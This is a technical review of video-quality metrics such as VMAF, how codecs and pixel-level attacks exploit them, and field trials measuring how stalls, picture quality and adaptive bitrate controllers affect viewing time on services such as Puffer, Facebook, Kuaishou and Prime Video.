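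To fix this, Chen and colleagues retrained the imitation after each codec update, using the codec's latest pictures and their true VMAF scores. They also kept a penalty for pixel error in the training objective. The imitation's scores then stayed close to the true ones, and the resulting codec needed about 23% less data than one trained on pixel error alone to reach the same VMAF. In a test with 41 people and ten images, it needed 17.7% less data for the same rated quality. Optimising VMAF therefore benefited viewers, though probably somewhat less than VMAF indicated.

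Training the codec on SSIM alone saved 29% of the data at equal SSIM, and adding the pixel penalty reduced the saving to 22%. But Chen and colleagues calculated SSIM only on brightness, and the codec trained on SSIM alone kept fine detail while its colours drifted.

By the 2020s researchers had rewritten VMAF so that training could use it directly, which removed the imitation as a source of error and exposed the score's own faults. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, took trained codecs and tuned either the encoder or the decoder further on NEG. They tracked pixel error as PSNR, a logarithmic measure on which a fall of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. For one codec, at matched bitrates:

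| Part tuned | Target | VMAF NEG | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 79.8 | 31.6 dB |
| Encoder | NEG only | 82.8 | 29.2 dB |
| Decoder | NEG only | 85.1 | 13.9 dB |
| Encoder | Mixture | 81.7 | 31.1 dB |

Tuning the decoder raised the NEG score by 5 points but multiplied the squared error by nearly 60. Horizontal lines and ringing covered the pictures, and two other codecs produced checkerboard patterns. Most of the damage came from the decoder's last few layers, which produce the final pixels.

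The mixture was 40% NEG, 40% MS-SSIM (SSIM computed at several scales) and 20% squared pixel error. It kept about three-fifths of the encoder's gain in NEG and avoided most of the extra error. Fingscheidt and colleagues chose the best mixtures by comparing those same three measures and inspecting sample pictures themselves, so viewers have yet to confirm the choice.

Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, adjusted pixels directly, without a codec. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, changing each pixel by at most one unit raised VMAF by up to 10 points with hardly any visible effect. The average gain grew roughly as the 2.2 power of the permitted change, so doubling the limit multiplied the gain by about 4.6. They also started from random noise and altered it until VMAF reached 100. The picture was still very poor at that point,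 but it improved noticeably when they continued to an unclipped score of 305.

Ding and colleagues offered an explanation for such failures in 2020, after running the same kind of recovery test on 17 other quality measures. Many measures discard information, so very different pictures can get the same score, and optimising that score won't necessarily produce the good one. For several of the measures, optimisation made a mildly compressed photograph worse. MS-SSIM keeps enough information for an optimiser to recover the original, which may be why it works well in mixtures.

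Researchers have continued to develop both attacks and defences. *Stable VMAF*, a 2025 paper by Lavrushkin and colleagues, reports two automatic attacks that raise VMAF by averages of 9.27 and 6.86 points. The researchers then trained a revised score on the attacked videos, and it resisted manipulation better than VMAF or NEG and agreed up to 5% better with viewers. MSU, the Moscow university where much of this work began, runs a public benchmark that tests more than 40 quality scores against nine attacks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Maximization and Targeting*, by Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues, studies attacks that transfer from image scores to video scores, which would let an attacker manipulate a video score without access to it.

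Netflix's 2026 version of VMAF also addresses a weakness that direct optimisation had exploited. Kuznetsov and colleagues traced some artefacts to DLM, a part of VMAF that measures lost detail but ignores what processing adds. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a feature that measures those additions, though the stated reason was ordinary blockiness. The attacks by Kuznetsov, Lavrushkin, Fingscheidt and their colleagues all predate this version, so they don't show how well it resists such attacks.

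### Why a menu of encoded versions limits the damage

A streaming controller picks one of perhaps six files that an encoder made earlier, so it cannot sharpen a frame or draw a checkerboard. In 2019 slides, Netflix describes using VMAF to compare its production controller's picks with the best picks possible in hindsight.

The number of options matters because only VMAF's errors on those options can affect the choice. Suppose VMAF is wrong by at most e points for any available version of a chunk. The highest-scoring version may be e points worse than its score, and the best version may be e points better than its score. Choosing by score therefore loses at most 2e points of real quality, or 8 points if e is 4. For someone who can set every pixel, e is the largest error over all possible pictures, which is probably enormous, judging by the noise that scored 100. The versions in a bitrate ladder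 are also ordinary compressed and rescaled video, which is what Netflix designed VMAF to assess.

Experiments on encoders support the same conclusion. Siniukov and colleagues cite a 2020 test by libaom's developers, in which filtering before compression cut the bitrate by 37.91% at equal VMAF, while better choices within the encoder alone cut it by 4.69%. Some of the larger reduction may reflect real improvement rather than exploitation of the score. In the experiment by Fingscheidt and colleagues, the tuned encoder was limited to pictures that a fixed decoder could produce, and it did far less harm. Nobody seems to have directly compared a controller with a pixel-level optimiser on the same score. But RDOS, whose reward is based on VMAF, ranked first in the 2020 viewer test, which is hard to reconcile with serious exploitation.

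The protection depends on how the service encoded its bitrate ladder. If it used an encoder mode tuned for VMAF, the files already have inflated scores. Siniukov and colleagues found that filters generally raised VMAF more at high bitrates. Suppose two rungs should score 70 and 80 points, and sharpening adds 2 to the lower and 8 to the higher. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 16, so a controller with a fixed penalty per second of stalling would accept 60% more stalling to move to the higher rung.

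Even with only six encodings to choose from for each chunk, a controller can stream a 48-chunk video in about 2 × 10³⁷ sequences. These differ in when the picture sharpens, when it gets worse and when playback stalls. The controller has little room to exploit the picture score, but plenty to exploit how a formula adds up a session, as Pensieve did by building up its buffer so that it could play high definition later.

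## How do stalls, picture quality and quality changes affect what viewers do?

Unlike the laboratory viewers who rated clips, people at home can leave when playback goes wrong, and large services log when they do. But stalls don't happen at random. People who experience them tend to have worse connections, and may also differ in what they watch and why, so simply comparing viewers who had stalls with those who didn't mixes the effect of the stalls with the effects of these other differences.

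### Buffering and viewing time

In *Understanding the Impact of Video Quality on User Engagement*, Dobrian, Awan and colleagues (2011) analysed more than two million views from five video providers, recorded by software inside the players in autumn 2010. They compared play time with start-up delay, average bitrate, the frequency of stalls, the share of frames the player displayed, and the buffering ratio (the share of a session spent stalled). The buffering ratio had the strongest overall link with play time.

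The link between buffering and viewing time varied with the content. During one of the last matches of the 2010 World Cup, each extra percentage point of buffering between 0% and 10% was associated with 3.8 minutes less viewing. The typical figure was about two minutes for other live video, one minute for television episodes, and almost nothing for clips of two to five minutes. Short clips have little viewing time to lose (5% of a three-minute clip is only nine seconds), so the last figure doesn't mean that people tolerate stalls in them.

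One percent of a 90-minute session is 54 seconds, so the World Cup figure works out to about four seconds of lost viewing for each second of stalling. Some of that loss need not come from annoyance, because a viewer who waits out a 54-second freeze and rejoins the match live has missed 54 seconds of it.

The buffering ratio also has a flaw, because it divides stall time by session length. A six-second stall is 10% of a one-minute session but under 0.2% of an hour-long one, so the same stall produces a higher ratio for a person who leaves early, whatever the reason. Dobrian and colleagues left quality changes out of their analysis for a similar reason. Most sessions had no more than two changes, so the number of changes per minute mainly reflected session length.

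Bitrate was harder to interpret. For one television episode, play time peaked at an average bitrate of 800 to 1,000 kbps and was lower at most higher averages. Many sessions in the higher range had buffered and switched bitrate because of a poor network, and Dobrian and colleagues attributed the shorter viewing mostly to the buffering. *Impacts of video Quality of Experience on User Engagement*, a study of the 2013 French Open tennis stream, also found that buffering was critical, start-up time was less so, and the content's popularity mattered too.

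### Comparing viewers who are alike

In *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013) tried to separate the effect of stalls from differences between viewers. They used logs of 23 million on-demand views by 6.7 million people over ten days. The logs came from players that used measurement software from Akamai, a company that delivers video for other businesses.

They started with views in which stalls added up to at least 1% of the video's length. For each one, they randomly picked another view of the same video by someone in the same country with the same type of connection, who had reached the same point without a stall. On average, the interrupted viewers watched 5.02% less of the video. For a 20-minute video, this means that 12 seconds or more of stalling cut viewing by about a minute. More stalling generally went with a larger drop in viewing.

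Matching supports a causal reading because it rules out some rival explanations. For example, a dull video can't explain the gap if both people were watching the same one. Connection type also matters. In a separate test of start-up delay, Krishnan and Sitaraman paired mobile and fibre viewers who had given up before the same video started. The mobile viewer waited longer more often than the fibre viewer did, by a margin of 38 percentage points. If videos also start more slowly on mobile, the people facing the longest delays would tend to be more patient, and a comparison that ignored connection type would underestimate the harm delay does.

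But matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Of two mobile viewers in the same country, one may be at home and the other on a train, where the signal drops out and the viewer stops watching because the journey ends. The pairs weren't matched on bitrate either, so the interrupted viewers may also have had blurrier pictures. Both problems would exaggerate the effect of stalling. A third would understate it, because viewers counted as interrupted only if they sat through stalls worth 1% of the video, which excluded people who left at the first brief freeze. With millions of views, the 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample size doesn't remove these biases. Krishnan and Sitaraman say their method increases confidence in a causal effect but doesn't prove one.

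Their best-known figure has weaker support. Viewers began to give up when a video took more than two seconds to start, and abandonment rose by 5.8% with each further second. That estimate comes from a line fitted to the raw data, without matching.

A video failure can also affect whether viewers come back. About 8% of viewers returned within a day after a visit that ended with a video failing to play, compared with 11% after a normal visit. Frequent visitors have more chances to encounter a failure, so Krishnan and Sitaraman also matched viewers on earlier visits and viewing time. The gap then shrank from 3 percentage points to 2.4.

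They considered a true experiment impractical, partly because deliberately degrading people's video raises ethical and legal problems. A service can instead randomly assign an improvement to some viewers. *Enhancing Playback Performance in Video Recommender Systems* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 test of software that runs on the viewer's device and re-ranks videos already stored there. Watch time rose by 0.8% overall and by 44% on poor networks. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than any matched comparison, but the software also changed which videos people saw, so the increase can't all be attributed to smoother playback.

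### Exits on Kuaishou

Jia and colleagues looked at individual chunks in their 1.5 million Kuaishou sessions, published in 2025. An exit here means leaving one short video, which is a much smaller decision than abandoning a film. The three parts of the linear formula went with very different changes in the exit rate:

| Difference in playback | Difference in exit rate |
|---|---|
| Lower or higher picture quality | around 0.001 |
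| A change of quality, compared with none | around 0.01 |
| A stall, compared with none | around 0.1, and up to about 0.3 |

A rise of 0.1 means ten more exits per hundred chunks. People still kept watching after roughly four in five stalls. Picture quality made little difference, and the step from HD to full HD made less difference than the steps up to HD.

Viewers were less likely to leave over a stall if they were more than 20 seconds into a session. Those watching in full HD tolerated stalls less than others did, which fits KSQI's rule that a stall hurts the experience more after a sharp picture. Several stalls led to many more exits than a single stall did.

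Tolerance for stalling varied widely. About 20% of active users put up with almost none, while another 20% sat through more than five seconds, some of them more than ten. Most people's tolerance changed little from day to day, which suggests that the variation reflects lasting differences between viewers as well as passing moods.

### How many chunks is a stall worth?

Jia and colleagues didn't convert their exit rates into weights for the formula, but a rough calculation is possible. When they scored controllers with the linear formula, they set μ to the top quality value, so one second of stalling cancels one chunk at top quality. On Pensieve's ladder, that second loses 4.3 points, close to the 4.0 points a chunk gains by playing at the top rung instead of the bottom one. In the exit data, the better picture lowers the chance of leaving by about 0.001 and a stall raises it by about 0.1,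 so it would take about a hundred chunks of better picture to make up for one stall.

| Trade | Linear formula | Exit rates |
|---|---|---|
| One stall, in chunks of better picture | about 1 (one-second stall) | about 100 |
| One quality change, in chunks of better picture | about 1 | about 10 |
| One stall, in quality changes | about 1 (one-second stall) | about 10 |

The formula's column assumes moves between the bottom and top rungs, whereas the exit data include smaller changes.

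Suppose a controller can fetch the next chunk at the top rung instead of the bottom one, at some risk of a one-second stall. Ignoring the smoothness penalty and later chunks, the top rung scores higher under the linear formula unless the risk exceeds 93%. Based on the exit rates, the controller should choose the bottom rung once the risk passes about 1%. MPC's "avoid rebuffering" weights, which double the stall penalty, would narrow that gap very little.

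The ratio of one hundred is a rough estimate. Each exit effect is known only to the nearest order of magnitude, so the true ratio could be a few dozen or several hundred. The logs also mix stalls of different lengths. If the typical effect of 0.1 came from a five-second stall, the formula's penalty would be five chunks and the gap would be twentyfold.

Jia and colleagues didn't match viewers, so confounding could distort both effects in the ratio. For example, people whose video stalls may have other reasons to leave. But for the true ratio to be as low as the formula's one-for-one trade, the effect of stalls measured from the logs would have to be too large, the effect of picture quality too small, or both, by a combined factor of about a hundred. The matched comparison of 2013 makes it unlikely that confounding explains most of the stall effect. The estimate for picture quality is more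 doubtful, because the difference between low definition and full HD may be hard to see on a phone. The same ratio might be far too high for a film on a large television.

### Why ratings and exits disagree

On Kuaishou, a single stall mattered more than any difference in picture quality, whereas picture quality mattered most in the 2020 rating study by Duanmu and colleagues. Both findings can be true because a correlation depends on how much each fault varies across the clips studied. Picture quality varied greatly in the laboratory but less on Kuaishou, where few users have connections too slow for the top bitrate.

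The total effect of a fault on exits also depends on how often it occurs. If one chunk in a thousand stalls and each stall raises the exit rate by 0.1, removing every stall would prevent 0.1 exits per thousand chunks. A better picture that lowered the exit rate by 0.001 on every chunk would prevent one exit per thousand chunks, even though one stall does a hundred times as much harm as one chunk of poor picture. A service where stalls are already rare may therefore gain little from removing them, which would help explain why Kuaishou's trial of three controllers found no clear difference in watch time.

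Interest in the content affects exits far more than it affects ratings. In the 2013 Akamai data, half of all views lasted under about 35 seconds, probably because people were sampling videos before settling on one. Dobrian and colleagues found that people who had waited up to 15 seconds for videos to start watched more videos than those who had hardly waited at all, probably because keener viewers were more willing to wait.

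Logs also misrepresent how patient viewers are with stalls. *Should I stay or should I go* used YouTube sessions recorded on computers from 2015 to 2017. Among sessions with a fairly high bitrate in which people had watched at least a fifth of the video, viewers abandoned 74% of those with a single stall of more than two seconds, compared with 80% of those with a single shorter stall. The paper's explanation is that viewers expect better playback after a long wait. But a stall is logged as long only if the viewer stays for it. If someone gives up after one second, the log shows a one-second stall, even if the video would have taken ten seconds to resume. This adds exits to the short-stall group and leaves the long-stall group with more patient viewers. If Kuaishou's logs have the same bias, they understate the effect of long stalls.

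The YouTube study also contradicts the Kuaishou ranking of faults, because drops in bitrate predicted abandonment better than stalls did. Among sessions with exactly one fault, a fairly high bitrate and more than half the video watched, 97% of those with a drop ended early, compared with 77% of those with a stall. The 97% figure includes only 141 abandoned sessions, and 91% of those ended at the moment of the drop, although people usually need a second or two to notice a blurrier picture and close the window. Some of the drops may therefore be a by-product of how the player or the recording software handled the end of a session. The viewers had also installed a browser extension to take part, and they may have lowered the quality by hand when playback was poor. The much larger Kuaishou sample is better evidence on how stalls and quality changes compare, at least for short videos.

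Rises in bitrate had mixed effects on YouTube. In sessions averaging 6 to 8 Mbps, people whose quality only went up abandoned less often than people with no faults. Viewers who started at around 1 Mbps and then saw a rise abandoned more often than those who stayed there. Kuaishou's viewers also left more often after rises. The smoothness penalty applies to rises from both low and high bitrates, but the YouTube result suggests that the right penalty depends on the starting bitrate. Faster connections could account for some of the difference, though.

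### Is behaviour the truer measure?

Jia and colleagues say that engagement reflects experience better than formulas or opinion scores do. Their attempts to predict exits support this for stalls. A neural network predicted who would leave with over 95% accuracy when given only chunks with a stall. When it was given all chunks, its accuracy was just above 60%, and about four in five of the exits it predicted didn't happen. Most exits have nothing to do with delivery, so they obscure small effects such as that of picture quality. A controller that learned only from exits would get a clear signal about stalls but a very weak one about picture quality, which laboratory viewers judge easily.

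People sometimes leave a video playing for a long time without looking at it. In 2010 logs of live video, Dobrian and colleagues found many long viewers whose players displayed only a fraction of the frames. They suspected that these people were listening to the commentary with the window hidden, and confirmed in tests that a hidden player displays only about 20% of its frames. A system that maximised play time without accounting for hidden players could wrongly learn that a jerky picture keeps people watching.

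Staying through a stall is also weak evidence of contentment. A viewer who waits ten seconds may be as annoyed as one who leaves after two, but want to see the end of the video. LingXi, the system that Jia and colleagues built to tune a controller to each viewer, takes more risks with people who tend to stay, so the most patient viewers could end up with more stalls. That may suit the service, because revenue usually depends on engagement, as Moldovan and Metzger of the University of Duisburg-Essen point out, while viewers want a good experience.

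One measure of behaviour can also change while another barely moves. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a randomised test of a new short-video recommender, with no change to playback. People skipped 6% fewer videos within the first three seconds, gave 8% fewer dislikes and shared 15% more. Total viewing time changed by only 0.03%, so a service that tracked only viewing time would have missed the other changes.

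## Do controllers with higher scores keep people watching longer?

People who get stalls also tend to have worse connections, and matching viewers in the logs can't remove every such difference. A randomised field test, or A/B test, avoids this problem by randomly assigning a controller to each session or viewer. With enough sessions, every group contains about the same mix of slow connections, dull programmes and impatient people. If one group then watches longer, and the gap is too big to be luck, the controller is the likely cause.

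A field test also uses real networks instead of a simulator. But stalls are so rare, and viewing times vary so much, that even a year-long trial can collect too little data to show whether controllers with higher scores keep people watching longer.

### How much data a trial needs

On Puffer, the public television-streaming experiment, the average session lasts about half an hour, but about 4% of sessions run for more than three hours. A few extra marathon sessions in one group can shift its average. The margins of error that Yan and colleagues published in 2020 imply that session lengths have a standard deviation of around 100 minutes, three times the average itself. A common rule of thumb for the number of sessions each group needs is

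$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. A trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. With Puffer's figures, the rule gives:

| Difference in viewing time | Per 32-minute session | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
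| 5% | 1.6 minutes | about 60,000 |
| 1% | 19 seconds | about 1.6 million |
| 0.2% | 4 seconds | about 39 million |

Stalls are also hard to measure, because they are rare. Puffer's main trial analysed 637,189 streams, where a stream is one channel watched without switching, and only 4% of them stalled. Each controller's stall figure therefore depends on about 5,000 streams, some of which stalled much more than others. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the 95% confidence interval on the share of time stalled was ±13% to ±21% of the average. Many papers had claimed improvements of about that size after live tests lasting hours or days.

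Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. A difference of 1.5% would take about 200 years of video. Puffer had about 60 people watching at any moment in early 2020, so it would need more than three years to collect that much. YouTube, which they understood to have over 60 million streams running at once, would need less than two minutes.

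### Five controllers on Puffer

Puffer streams six American television channels free to anyone who signs up. It encodes each two-second chunk in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kbps. The controllers run on Puffer's server instead of in the player, which makes them easy to swap. Viewers don't know which one they have. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and streamed 13.1 years of video.

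The Puffer study compared the buffer-based rule BBA with MPC, RobustMPC, Pensieve and Fugu. MPC, RobustMPC and Fugu all planned to maximize the same linear formula, with quality measured by SSIM. According to Puffer's notes on adding BOLA to the platform, its controllers use SSIM in decibels, where 0.90 is 10 dB and 0.99 is 20 dB. The smoothness weight λ was 1 and the stall weight μ was 100, so one second of stalling cancelled a 1 dB improvement in 100 chunks, or 200 seconds of video.

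Putting the trial's averages into that formula gives a rough score per chunk for each controller, shown here beside the published results:

| Controller | Time stalled | SSIM | Change between chunks | Rough score | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 15.6 | 33.6 ± 0.9 min |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 15.4 | 30.8 ± 0.8 min |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 15.1 | 32.1 ± 0.8 min |
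| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 14.9 | 31.6 ± 0.8 min |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 14.8 | 31.0 ± 0.8 min |

Fugu has the highest score and the longest sessions, but MPC has the second-highest score and the shortest sessions. BBA scored lower than MPC, yet its viewers stayed 1.3 minutes longer. That gap is only just outside the margin of error, and with ten possible pairs of controllers, one reversal like this could easily occur by chance.

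Fugu's viewers stayed 5% to 9% longer than the others. An early version of the paper, from 2019, reported a gain of 10% to 20%, but the final version used more data, and the team had fixed bugs in its analysis software. Fugu's lead over BBA was 1.5 minutes, and combining the two margins of error gives a range of about 0.3 to 2.7 minutes, or 1% to 8%. Based on this trial, the improvement could be anywhere from barely useful to very large.

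### Why did Fugu's viewers stay?

Comparing Fugu with MPC is close to an ideal test of the formula, because both controllers maximised the same formula and planned in the same way, differing only in their forecasts. MPC forecast a single speed from recent downloads, while Fugu used a neural network, trained on Puffer's sessions, to estimate the probability of each possible download time for a chunk of a given size.

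Suppose the buffer holds three seconds of video and the next chunk has a 95% chance of arriving in 1.5 seconds and a 5% chance of taking eight. The average download time is about 1.8 seconds, so a planner that uses only this average predicts no stall. Fugu includes the 5% chance of a five-second stall, which averages out to 0.25 seconds. It subtracts 25 points for this, more than the chunk's picture quality could add. In a small live test, a version of Fugu with single-number forecasts stalled five times as much as the normal version.

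Better forecasts raised the score, and sessions were 2.8 minutes longer on average. If better playback caused the increase, the formula was pushing the controller in the right direction. But session lengths were distributed almost identically up to three hours, and the whole difference came from the 4% of sessions that lasted longer. To account for it, those sessions would have to be about 70 minutes longer on average.

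In three hours at the average rates, a viewer would see about 14 seconds of stalling with Fugu and 24 with MPC. It seems unlikely that ten seconds less stalling made people watch for another 70 minutes while better playback had no visible effect on viewers who left earlier. Stalls are unevenly distributed, so some MPC viewers saw much more stalling than average, but that should have shortened some of the shorter sessions too. The sessions of more than three hours would also include sets left on with nobody watching.

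Puffer also assigned a controller to each session rather than to each viewer. If a bad session with one controller made someone less likely to return, a comparison of session lengths would miss that harm. If they did return, their next session might use a different controller.

### Pensieve on real connections, and a successor

Pensieve was the only controller in the 2019 trial trained by reinforcement learning, and it did not beat the much simpler BBA. Pensieve stalled about as much as BBA, within the margin of error, and its picture quality was 0.3 dB worse. Its viewers stayed for 31.6 minutes on average, compared with 32.1 for BBA. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the worse picture did not measurably shorten sessions.

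Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it maximised bitrate, while the trial measured SSIM. Only BBA achieved a higher bitrate. The other four controllers also received the SSIM of every available version of the upcoming chunks. Careless training is unlikely to explain Pensieve's results, since Yan and colleagues asked its designers for advice, trained six versions and picked the best. In January 2020 they tried another version, trained on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

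Later results on the same platform show that reinforcement learning itself was not the obstacle. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a controller called Gelato, with the same reward weights as Fugu's formula. Gelato received the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks. In the Puffer recordings used for training, fewer than 6.5% of connections were slower on average than the bitrate of the best version, so a controller trained on random recordings would rarely encounter a slow connection. To include more of these difficult examples, Plume groups the recordings by their characteristics and draws equally from each group.

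In a comparison from October 2022 to October 2023 that covered 58.9 years of video, Gelato stalled 78% less than an early version of Fugu and 81% less than BBA. Its SSIM was 0.12 dB higher than Fugu's and 0.15 dB higher than BBA's. Gelato stalled 45% less than the version of BOLA that Alomar and colleagues had retuned with CausalSim when it was trained on randomly chosen recordings, and 75% less when it was trained on recordings selected by Plume.

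Gelato gets surprisingly little credit for this under the formula because its quality varied more between chunks than Fugu's did, by 0.77 dB against 0.53. If Fugu still stalled 0.13% of the time, as in 2019, Gelato would gain 0.12 points for picture quality and 0.20 for fewer stalls, but lose 0.24 for the extra variation. The net gain would be 0.08 points on a score of more than 15, although viewers would see about a fifth as much stalling. Patel and colleagues followed Puffer's convention of comparing controllers on SSIM and stalling. Comparing viewing times from that year would be a useful test, because the formula rates the two controllers almost equally despite the large difference in stalling.

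### Facebook's search for weights

Facebook tested a relative of Pensieve on a much larger audience in 2019. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, called ABRL, which two of Pensieve's designers helped to build. The company wanted a controller that beat the existing one on both bitrate and stalling. Nobody could say in advance which exchange rate between the two would produce such a controller, so the researchers left the reward's weights open:

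$$r = w_b\,b^{v_b} - w_d\,d^{v_d} + w_c\,[d>0]$$

Here b is the bitrate of the chunk, d is the length of any stall, and the bracket is 1 if playback stalled and 0 if it didn't. The exponents v_b and v_d let the reward change nonlinearly with bitrate and stall length. With v_b below 1, for example, each extra megabit adds less than the one before. A negative w_c subtracts a fixed amount for every stall, however short, which the linear formula can't do. The reward has no smoothness penalty.

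To choose the five numbers, the researchers trained a controller with one set of values, measured its bitrate and stalling on recordings not used in training, and then tried other values. They were looking for the highest picture quality that kept stalling within 5% of the existing controller's level. Each attempt required a complete training run, so they could not try every combination. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untried values would do and how uncertain each prediction is, and picks the most promising values to try next. After 64 random starting points, they needed three more rounds to find settings that beat the existing controller on both measures in simulation.

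This turns the weights into settings for producing a controller with the desired results, rather than a measure of how much viewers mind a stall. The judgement about viewers now lies in the limit on stalling, which starts from the existing controller's balance. If Facebook's engineers had got that balance wrong, the search would mostly have preserved the mistake.

Engineers wanted to understand the controller before they released it, so they replaced the trained network with a linear rule that used only three fitted numbers to choose a bitrate from the forecast speed and the buffer level. In simulation, average stalling was 0.8% higher with the rule than with the network. A week-long live trial then compared the rule with the existing controller in more than 30 million sessions. The rule increased average bitrate by 1.6%, reduced stalling by 0.4% and increased watch time by 0.2%.

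The bitrate gain is solid, since it was clearly positive on every day of the trial, but Yan and colleagues point out that the change in stalling was within the statistical noise. Mao and colleagues give no margin of error for watch time. If viewing times varied as much on Facebook as on Puffer, 30 million sessions split into two equal groups would leave a margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, as large as the gain in watch time. Facebook's sessions may vary less, so the gain could be real, but this trial is weak evidence that ABRL kept people watching longer.

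The benefits were larger on slow connections. Among sessions with a measured speed below 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalling fell by 2.4%. Grouping sessions this way can skew the comparison, because a controller that fetches larger chunks can record a higher speed on the same connection, which moves some sessions out of the slow group. Grouping people by speeds measured before the trial would avoid this.

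### Why Kuaishou's trial found no difference

There was less room for improvement by 2025, when Jia and colleagues reported Kuaishou's five-day comparison of three controllers. The controller with the highest formula score did not significantly increase watch time, and each of the three led on watch time at some point during the test.

Either a higher score has no effect on viewing, or the effect was too small for the trial to detect. Jia and colleagues' figures let us estimate how small it might be.

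More than 90% of Kuaishou's users see no stall in a day, and more than 99% see at most two, so the average might be around 0.15 stalls per person per day. The largest difference in stall time between the controllers was about 2%, which would mean 0.003 fewer stalls per person per day. If each stall raises the chance of leaving by 0.1, as the exit rates suggest, that prevents 0.0003 departures per person per day. Even if each departure lost Kuaishou a full hour of viewing, and not just the rest of one short video, the gain would be about one second per person per day. People spend an average of 125.6 minutes a day on the platform, so viewing time would rise by about 0.01%.

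Hardly any trial could detect an effect that small, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the formula is right. For comparison, Jia and colleagues report that LingXi, their personalised system, increased watch time by 0.15%. A saturated service like this is a poor place to test a formula's stall penalty, because most viewers would have the same experience with any of the controllers.

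Jia and colleagues go further and conclude that the linear formula is becoming ineffective for distinguishing controllers by viewers' experience. The trial's results are consistent with that conclusion, but they would have been the same with a perfect formula if the controllers were all about equally good.

A better test would focus on the people whose playback can still improve. About 10% of Kuaishou's users have average connection speeds below the top bitrate. If a controller raised their viewing by 2% and changed nothing for anyone else, the overall gain would be 0.2%. Analysing those users alone makes the effect ten times as large, while the margin of error grows only about threefold, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people.

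### Fewer quality changes on Prime Video

The largest gain in viewing at a commercial service came from a controller designed to change quality less often. *SODA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on live streams at Amazon Prime Video. Live streams need a short buffer because a long one would put viewers far behind the action. With at most 20 seconds of video stored, a small change in the buffer can make an ordinary buffer-based controller switch bitrates repeatedly.

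Part of their case for reducing quality changes is a chart from a sports event, which shows that people watched less than 10% of a stream when quality changed at more than 20% of chunks. This is weak evidence, because the rate of changes tends to be high for anyone who leaves early, whatever the reason. Dobrian and colleagues set quality changes aside in 2011 because of the same problem.

The trial is better evidence. It randomly assigned viewers to SODA or to Amazon's existing controller and ran for more than a week in over ten countries. SODA's group watched for more than 50,000 hours. On set-top boxes, quality changes fell by 88.8% and average viewing time rose by 5.91%. In web browsers, quality changes fell by 81.8% and the share of time stalled fell by 53.0%. Viewing time also rose in browsers and on smart televisions.

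Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. The margin for each would be about ±4 percentage points if viewing times varied as much as on Puffer, the hours were split evenly among the three kinds of device, and the comparison groups were as large. A gain of 5.91% would then be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is probably somewhat overstated because it is the largest of the three. All three results moved in the same direction, which is reassuring.

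SODA improved bitrate and stalling as well as smoothness on every kind of device, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the extra viewing came from steadier quality. The fall in stalling alone might explain a good part of it. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the linear formula needs a heavier smoothness penalty.

SODA also reduces changes in a different way from the linear formula. At each step it plans ahead to minimise

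$$\text{cost} = \text{distortion} + \beta\, b(x) + \gamma\,\big(v(r_n)-v(r_{n-1})\big)^2$$

where v measures the distortion at bitrate r, x is the buffer level, and β and γ are weights. Squaring the change makes one large jump cost more than two smaller ones that cover the same distance, whereas the linear formula charges the same for both. The formula has no term for stall time. Instead, b(x) grows with the square of the distance below a target buffer level. With a target of ten seconds, a buffer of eight seconds adds 4 points before weighting and a buffer of four seconds adds 36, so SODA starts to react well before playback stops.

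The linear formula can lead a controller to stall in order to keep quality steady. Chen and colleagues show a session in which RobustMPC kept fetching the highest bitrate and stalled 29 times in 200 seconds, which they note was the best behaviour under its formula. Under Pensieve's weights, dropping from 4.3 to 2.85 Mbps for one chunk and then returning loses 1.45 points for lower quality and 2.9 for the two changes, or 4.35 in all. A one-second stall loses 4.3 points, so the stall scores slightly better. Without the smoothness penalty, a stall would score better than the drop only if it lasted less than about a third of a second.

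Raising the smoothness weight, λ, would make this worse. Prime Video's results favour controllers that keep quality steady by protecting the buffer, but they don't support accepting more stalls to get fewer quality changes. To find the right λ, a service would have to run several versions of one controller that differ only in that weight, and compare those with similar stalling and picture quality.

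### When the two groups share a network

Random assignment makes the groups alike, but they can still affect each other. If viewers with the new controller and viewers with the old one share a congested link, the bandwidth one group uses is unavailable to the other. A controller that takes more than its share looks good partly because it slows down the other group's streams. If it takes less, it leaves extra capacity that improves the results of the group it is being compared with.

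Spang, Hannan and colleagues demonstrated this in a laboratory in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021). Ten applications shared a link, and each used either one or two connections. In every mixed test, applications with two connections got twice the speed of those with one, so two connections would look better in an A/B test. When all ten switched to two, none of them got faster, because the link's capacity had not changed. The share of data they had to resend rose by 200%.

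The same researchers, some of them at Netflix, then looked for the problem in real streaming. Early in the pandemic, Netflix had capped its bitrates to relieve overloaded networks. Its traffic fell by 25% in many countries and congestion eased. But when Netflix capped only some of the viewers on a congested network, they appeared to get slightly slower connections than uncapped viewers.

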